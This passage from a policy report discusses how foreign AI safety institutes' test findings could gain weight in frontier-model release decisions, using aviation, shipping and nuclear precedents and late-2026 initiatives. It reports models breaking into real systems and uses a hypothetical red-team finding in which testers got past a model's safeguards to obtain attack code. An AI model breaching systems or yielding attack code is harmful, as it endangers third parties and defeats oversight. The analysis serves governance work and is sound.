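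Another explanation is expertise. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, who study international organisations as bureaucracies, argue that such bodies gain authority partly because governments regard them as knowledgeable and impartial. This helps explain why the 67 aviation assessments were taken seriously in 1997 and why the EMA admits foreign experts to its discussions. It does not explain the outcome of 2011, when the IAEA had plenty of expertise and an obvious reason to use it. In these cases, expertise led governments to listen to advisers, but other factors determined whether advisers also gained a right to inspect.

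Anne-Marie Slaughter's work on government networks fits OPEN and the reactor reviews best. She describes how national officials deal directly with their foreign counterparts, exchange information and adopt one another's methods without a treaty. The network of AI institutes works in much the same way. Her account shows how an adviser can influence decisions without formal power, but it explains less about why some voluntary arrangements became compulsory.

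Daniel Drezner emphasizes power, arguing that international regulation works when the governments with the largest markets agree on it. Access to the American market backed the aviation standards, the big trading powers negotiated the food agreement, and the United States and China both resisted compulsory nuclear reviews. Shipping fits his explanation less well, because IMO's history mentions no great power that forced the change. Still, his explanation accounts for more of the turning points than the other three. It is also the least encouraging for a foreign AI institute, since better testing does little to change which governments have power.

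### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table shows where they were present and whether frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Where it was present | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A visible accident | Aviation; nuclear power, with opposite results | Partly: models have broken into real systems, but without a disaster |
| A penalty from markets or other states | Aviation, shipping, food | Partly: the EU can restrict a model in its own market |
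| Stable access | Aviation and shipping once audits were compulsory; EU nuclear reviews | No |
| Repeated use | Aviation, shipping, food, nuclear reviews | Yes for AISI; no for joint tests since July 2025 |
| Consent of the strongest states under review | Aviation, shipping, food | No |

An accident creates an opportunity that may not last. One government could act alone within two years of the 1990 crash, but after Fukushima dozens of governments had to agree, and the opportunity had largely gone by the autumn. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tightened its own security, but no government is publicly known to have accepted a duty to let foreign institutes test its developers' models. A worse incident might produce such a duty, but it might also lead the developer's home government to classify more of its testing and share less, because findings shared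 to warn an ally could also help an attacker.

The market penalty works differently in AI. The United States could insist on ICAO's aviation standards because other countries wanted access to American passengers. With AI, those countries want access to American models, and the US government decides whether they get it. The EU could close its own large market, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access to enforce global rules. But a European penalty cannot be applied to a model that its developer keeps off the European market, such as Mythos 5.1. Shipping had an extra safeguard because ships have to enter foreign ports, where inspectors can detain them. A model can stay on servers in its home country and still be used to attack computers abroad.

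Advisers' access to frontier models is far less secure than access under the older schemes. ICAO's members all signed identical terms, so no government could bargain for an easier audit. AISI needs the consent of each company and, in practice, of the White House. An adviser that depends on such consent has to keep those who grant it satisfied, which ICAO's inspectors no longer needed to do after 1999.

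Repeated use is the condition an institute can do most to meet by itself. ICAO's voluntary assessments were persuasive because ICAO applied one method to 67 states and found a problem many of them shared. AISI's cyber tests already allow some comparisons between developers. If such tests repeatedly revealed the same weakness in several companies' models, governments would find the weakness harder to dismiss as one developer's mistake.

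The last condition is the hardest to meet. Nearly every ICAO member has an aviation authority to audit, so a state that accepts inspection knows that its rivals face the same. In 2011, by contrast, only 29 of the IAEA's 151 members had nuclear power, and some of those 29 opposed compulsory reviews. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, with most leading developers in the United States or China. Compulsory reviews would therefore fall mainly on two rival governments, while most other countries would only gain from them. Both governments also have military reasons to keep their best models from foreign inspectors. They might not refuse again as in 2011, but they would have stronger reasons to.

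Having so few developers makes supervision easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. It also finds that many steps in the supply of AI chips depend on one to three firms, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An institute on good terms with five companies could therefore cover much of the field, but losing one of them would leave a large gap. The advantage may also shrink as open-weight models catch up.

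Speed is the other major difference. Aviation took four years to move from voluntary to compulsory inspection, and shipping took more than nine. The EU adopted its nuclear directive three years after Fukushima and didn't start the first topical review until 2017. AI models, by contrast, solved AISI's hardest cyber simulation sooner than the institute had predicted. A treaty that required a particular test would probably be out of date before it took effect.

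ICAO largely avoids this problem because it audits institutions, which change more slowly than technology. It checks whether a government has suitable laws, qualified inspectors and a way of resolving known problems. The same checks would make sense for AI and could be done every few years, but they would not cover individual release decisions, where advisers may have only weeks to respond. OPEN is the closest precedent for those decisions because its foreign experts join while the assessment is under way, without waiting for a treaty to give them a vote.

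## Giving the advice more weight

Governments can make outside advice harder to ignore without giving the adviser a vote. Their options, from weakest to strongest, are to require a published answer to each finding, give institutes a legal right to test models, accept one another's test results, let an adviser trigger a new review, or open their markets only to AI from countries with approved oversight.

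A hypothetical dispute helps to compare these measures. On day 0, a foreign institute reports that it got past a model's safeguards and obtained working attack code in 30 of 100 attempts. The home government's institute had succeeded in only 2 of 100, a difference too large to be due to chance. The developer trusts the lower figure and plans to launch on day 10.

### A published duty to respond

A government can adopt a policy requiring its officials to respond, but a later minister could easily drop it. Legislation would last longer. The access agreement or a law on frontier models could require a company to respond. The EU would need to change least. The Commission could amend its regulation on the scientific panel to require the AI Office to give reasons for closing a qualified alert. However, a British or Japanese law could not make the US Commerce Department respond to a foreign institute.

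The duty to answer makes decision-makers commit to a reason that others can check later. It fails if the answers are vague or come after the release. A useful rule would therefore set a deadline before the release and require a separate answer to each finding. Until the developer has fixed a flaw, the public version could leave out details that would help an attacker.

In the invented dispute, the developer replies on day 5, citing the home institute's 2% figure and mentioning that those testers used standard prompts. The foreign institute can now explain the gap between the two results, because its own team spent a week refining its prompts, as a determined attacker might. It can give this explanation to the developer and the home government, but the model still launches on day 10 unless one of them changes its mind.

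### A statutory right of access

A right of access needs legislation that names the tester and the models covered. The law also has to specify how long before release the testing starts, and whether the tester gets records of the model's reasoning or a version without safeguards. Otherwise a developer could comply by handing over an ordinary user account two days before release.

The European Commission has such a right and AISI does not. British ministers want an international agreement before they introduce dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). AISI will therefore probably depend on developers' consent well into 2027. In October the government was considering a narrower law, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). It would require companies to report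 serious AI incidents, so AISI would learn about problems after they happen.

An institute with a legal right to test models could publish an unwelcome finding without fear of losing access to the next model. But the law could not override another country's export controls, and a developer might avoid the test by not releasing its model in a small market. If many countries passed such laws, many more testers would hold copies of unreleased models.

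In the dispute, the foreign institute demands the final version and runs both sets of prompts. It gets 3 successes with the home institute's prompts and 31 with its own, so both original results were sound. That settles the facts by about day 7. The developer can still launch on day 10, because the right to test a model doesn't include the power to delay its launch.

### Recognising one another's results

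Under mutual recognition, a result from an approved institute counts in another country as if a domestic tester had produced it. Governments would have to agree on which institutes and tests qualify, and some would have to change their rules to let officials rely on foreign evidence. Trager and colleagues describe a working example, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment. Its testing bodies review one another's work, and countries may not repeat a test that another member's body has done. This rule stops countries from using extra tests to make approval more burdensome or political.

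Developers would benefit immediately, since one test could satisfy several governments. Small countries could rely on tests they can't afford to run. A foreign institute's findings would also go into the official file with the same standing as a domestic institute's. No public agreement gives AISI's findings that standing in Washington.

A ban on repeat tests would be a mistake for frontier models, at least for now. Testers of electrical equipment follow settled procedures, but scorers in the Network's agent exercise often disagreed, and the Network's shared guidance does not yet cover safeguards. If the home institute in the dispute had tested first, a ban would have stopped anyone from finding the 30% result.

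Without a ban, the authority has two valid but conflicting results, so the agreement needs a rule for handling them. The rule could be to treat the more worrying result as correct until a joint retest explains the difference. Two institutes could finish a retest before day 10, but only if they had already agreed who supplies the model and who scores the answers.

### A power to trigger a fresh review

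An adviser with the power to ask for a review can make the authority reconsider, but the authority still decides. The law has to state who may ask for a review, what evidence they need, how long the review may take and whether the launch must be delayed until it ends.

Governments also need a release decision to reconsider, so the UK and the US would first have to create a formal approval stage, such as the "release gate" that Belfield proposes. At that stage, regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a potentially high-risk model. They could first ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The EU's qualified alert is the nearest existing power, but it does not automatically delay a launch.

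If the launch has to wait, developers have a strong reason to settle findings early, so the power could be effective even if advisers seldom used it. It is also easy to abuse. A government could ask for reviews to give its own companies time to catch up, and an overly cautious institute might ask for one after every ambiguous result. An authority that resents the interruption might just confirm its first decision. Requiring support from two institutes in different countries and limiting the review to two weeks would reduce the misuse of requests, and a published explanation would help with automatic confirmation.

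In the dispute, a second institute supports the request and the launch moves from day 10 to day 24. Testers from a third country repeat both sets of prompts and get 28 successes with the refined set. The authority can then require a better safeguard, or allow the launch and explain why it accepts the risk.

### Market access that depends on approved oversight

Trager and colleagues, one of whom now chairs the EU's scientific panel, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. National regulators would still oversee companies and individual models. The plan borrows from the aviation and shipping audits and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

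1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI. In one version, countries would have to license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Participating countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.
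4. If members want a stronger system, they make these bans a condition of certification.

The organisation would need no special treaty powers, because each country would enforce the bans through its own trade law. International agreements often depend on governments finding the political will to punish violators. Making the bans compulsory addresses this weakness, because a country that refused to punish a violator would risk losing its own certification. Trager and colleagues cite research in which treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. They admit that the stronger version would be harder to start and could collapse if a few large markets left.

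Enforcement would be difficult. A customs officer can't see which model helped to design a machine or write its software, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also propose a licensing threshold that is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, though they expect regulators to adjust it. The biggest problem would arise if the United States stayed out, because the members would then have to ban the AI products that many of their own companies most want to buy.

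The organisation would not choose between 30% and 2% in the disputed case, but at its next audit it would ask whether the home country's regulator had noticed and resolved the conflict. By then the model might have been on sale for a year. But if the regulator had ignored a series of such conflicts, all of the country's AI exports would be at risk, a far heavier penalty than one late launch.

### An international agency or a national licence

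Belfield's proposal also links national regulation to international oversight. Under national rules, companies would submit a risk assessment before a very large training run, protect the model against theft, report how they use their data centres, and pass a final check before releasing the model. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and check that countries follow the safety rules.

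The agency would grow out of the network of national institutes. The network's members would first run tests together and agree on safeguards at summits. Later, the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. In December 2026, governments were still at an early stage of this process.

As an incentive, Belfield proposes letting only countries with approved regulation import the most advanced AI chips. This would work well on countries that depend on imported chips, but would do much less to persuade the United States, which already controls their export. The plan also depends on the best models continuing to need enormous computing power. Belfield concedes that it would be "much less motivating" if that changed, because regulators could no longer find every important developer by looking for very large data centres.

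ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group that warns of human extinction, would turn the national institutes themselves into regulators. They would issue three licences:

- a training licence for models above 10^25 operations
- a compute licence for large data centres and cloud providers, which would have to know their customers and track their hardware
- an application licence for products built on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the product adds no significant capability.

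An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. A Scientific Advisory Group would give the Board "expert input". Under the brief, the group has no vote and the Board doesn't have to respond to its advice, so the group would be in much the same position as today's advisers. In the invented dispute, the home institute would also be judging a challenge to its own test.

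The regulator would ban some capabilities outright, including the ability to improve other AI systems. Banning that capability would now disrupt the industry's normal work. AISI wrote in November 2026 that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

### The political openings of late 2026

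In late 2026, governments announced several plans that could lead to some of these measures. The table separates published wording from aims that still need an agreement.

| Date | Initiative | Published wording | Still an intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Carolina Principles of the G20, a group of large economies | Non-binding advice to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI | Adoption by G20 leaders in Miami in December |
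| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | A request for independent tests, common standards and shared incident reports | An international institution |
| 25–26 September | US–China dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits; a channel for reporting incidents | Sharing methods for testing models before release |
| 9 November | Paris Declaration | A promise to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | A common framework for evaluating models |
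| 30 November | Manchester Compact | Four principles from the British prime minister | An agreement among G20 leaders in November 2027 |

The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the September call led by Norway and Finland, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for qualified evaluators, but did not promise to pass laws. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement creates no agency, sets no technical thresholds and makes no test compulsory.

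The signatories also asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a meeting would be a weak form of triggered review. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally favours a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency but left the institution's form open so that critics of the UN could join, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

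The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Britain's absence was awkward because Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to take the discussion further.

Britain, France and Japan did sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) seven weeks later, with six other governments and nine companies. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Google or xAI. The developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", wording that would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

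The promise to publish findings is more useful. The signatories also agreed to create a public repository, which could include test results and methods. If they also included each developer's reply to a finding, they would achieve much of what a duty to respond publicly would, without waiting for new laws.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" through the G20 in 2027 (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to carry out, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

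On 30 November Burnham named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out. The others cover human control, openness about risks and public benefit. Burnham promised that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. For now, the government is only offering AISI's help with evaluations, which companies can decline.

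The timetable is slow. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham has said the world can't wait that long. According to enikos.gr, relaying a Politico analysis of 4 December, some in government expect technical standards first, which companies would largely police themselves, and then a formal agreement, which the United States or China would probably resist. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the structure of their system within six months of a summit. If that summit were the Manchester one, the structure would be settled by May 2028.

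American support looks unlikely for now. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). That month his administration also won unanimous G20 support for the Carolina Principles (Eastland, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). Australia, Canada and Germany, all G20 members, also signed the call to explore an international institution. They can defend both positions if the principles concern only national regulators, but the US could cite the principles against any compact that includes a new inspectorate.

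The US–China dialogue involves the two governments that matter most. Berkowitz (2026) reported the White House's announcement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither statement gives other countries or their institutes a role.

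Before a summit in Shenzhen planned for 18–19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would also share best practices for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* specifies that this meant testing before release. Both articles describe American goals before the meeting, so they are not evidence of an agreement. If the two governments compared methods, they might settle on tests that the Network's other members did not help design.

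### Objections to stronger advice

Defenders of national control worry about leaks. Trager and colleagues share this concern because states with weaker AI industries might use an international body to learn technological secrets, as some historians believe happened in the nuclear field. They propose that national regulators deal with companies while the international organisation audits the regulators. This protects secrets under certification, but not under a right of access or a fresh review, where outsiders have to handle the model. In those cases, the home government could reasonably require foreign testers to work in its secure facilities, given AISI's accident in July.

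The fear of delay is easier to answer, because a fresh review with a two-week limit would delay a developer about as long as OpenAI waited, at the US government's request, between opening GPT-5.6 to approved partners and launching it publicly.

Foreign leverage is a more serious problem. The home authority would keep the final decision, but even a short delay at the right moment could help a foreign competitor. The power to trigger a review should therefore go only to institutes whose ministers can't direct their findings. AISI might not qualify without a change in the law, because ministers can change its mandate.

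Advocates of binding rules, such as ControlAI, have the opposite complaint, that companies' safety commitments remain voluntary. Outside testing can make a voluntary system look stricter than it is, because a developer can announce that a government institute tested its model even after ignoring every result. Supporters of advisory work can reply that legislators need evidence to write good rules, and that refusing to test will not bring a law any closer. This reply is convincing only if the institute can publish what it found, what it could not test and whether the developer responded. If the access agreement forbids all of that, the institute should consider turning it down.

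Evaluators that gain formal power could lose developers' voluntary help, such as special test configurations or early versions of a model. Once a finding can lead to a penalty, company lawyers may limit this help to the legal minimum. Governments could reduce the risk by leaving penalties to a separate regulator and letting the institute negotiate for more access than the law requires.

The EU's AI Office has combined testing with enforcement only since August 2026, so it is too early to know whether companies have become less open. Voluntary access has also failed when AISI needed it, as with Mythos 5.1. At least one leading developer accepts some legal duties. IBTimes UK reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

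Countries outside the Network have reason to ask whose advice would count. Eight of the 20 countries behind the September call, including South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, neither belong to the Network nor have a voice in it through the EU. If governments recognised only members' results, other countries would have to accept members' view of which risks matter.

Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier developers seats on the organisation's board, and the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it themselves. But they warn that powerful states may not join without extra influence, such as weighted votes or permanent seats. The International Atomic Energy Agency made a similar compromise by reserving ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

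The offers of late 2026 are more modest. The Paris signatories want the Network to make its methods and results more accessible to other regions, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. These offers would help governments use advice but not contribute findings of their own. A fairer rule would recognise findings from any country whose laboratory passes the same quality check. Even some members might struggle to pass. Kenya, for example, would probably need its own computing power and access to models.
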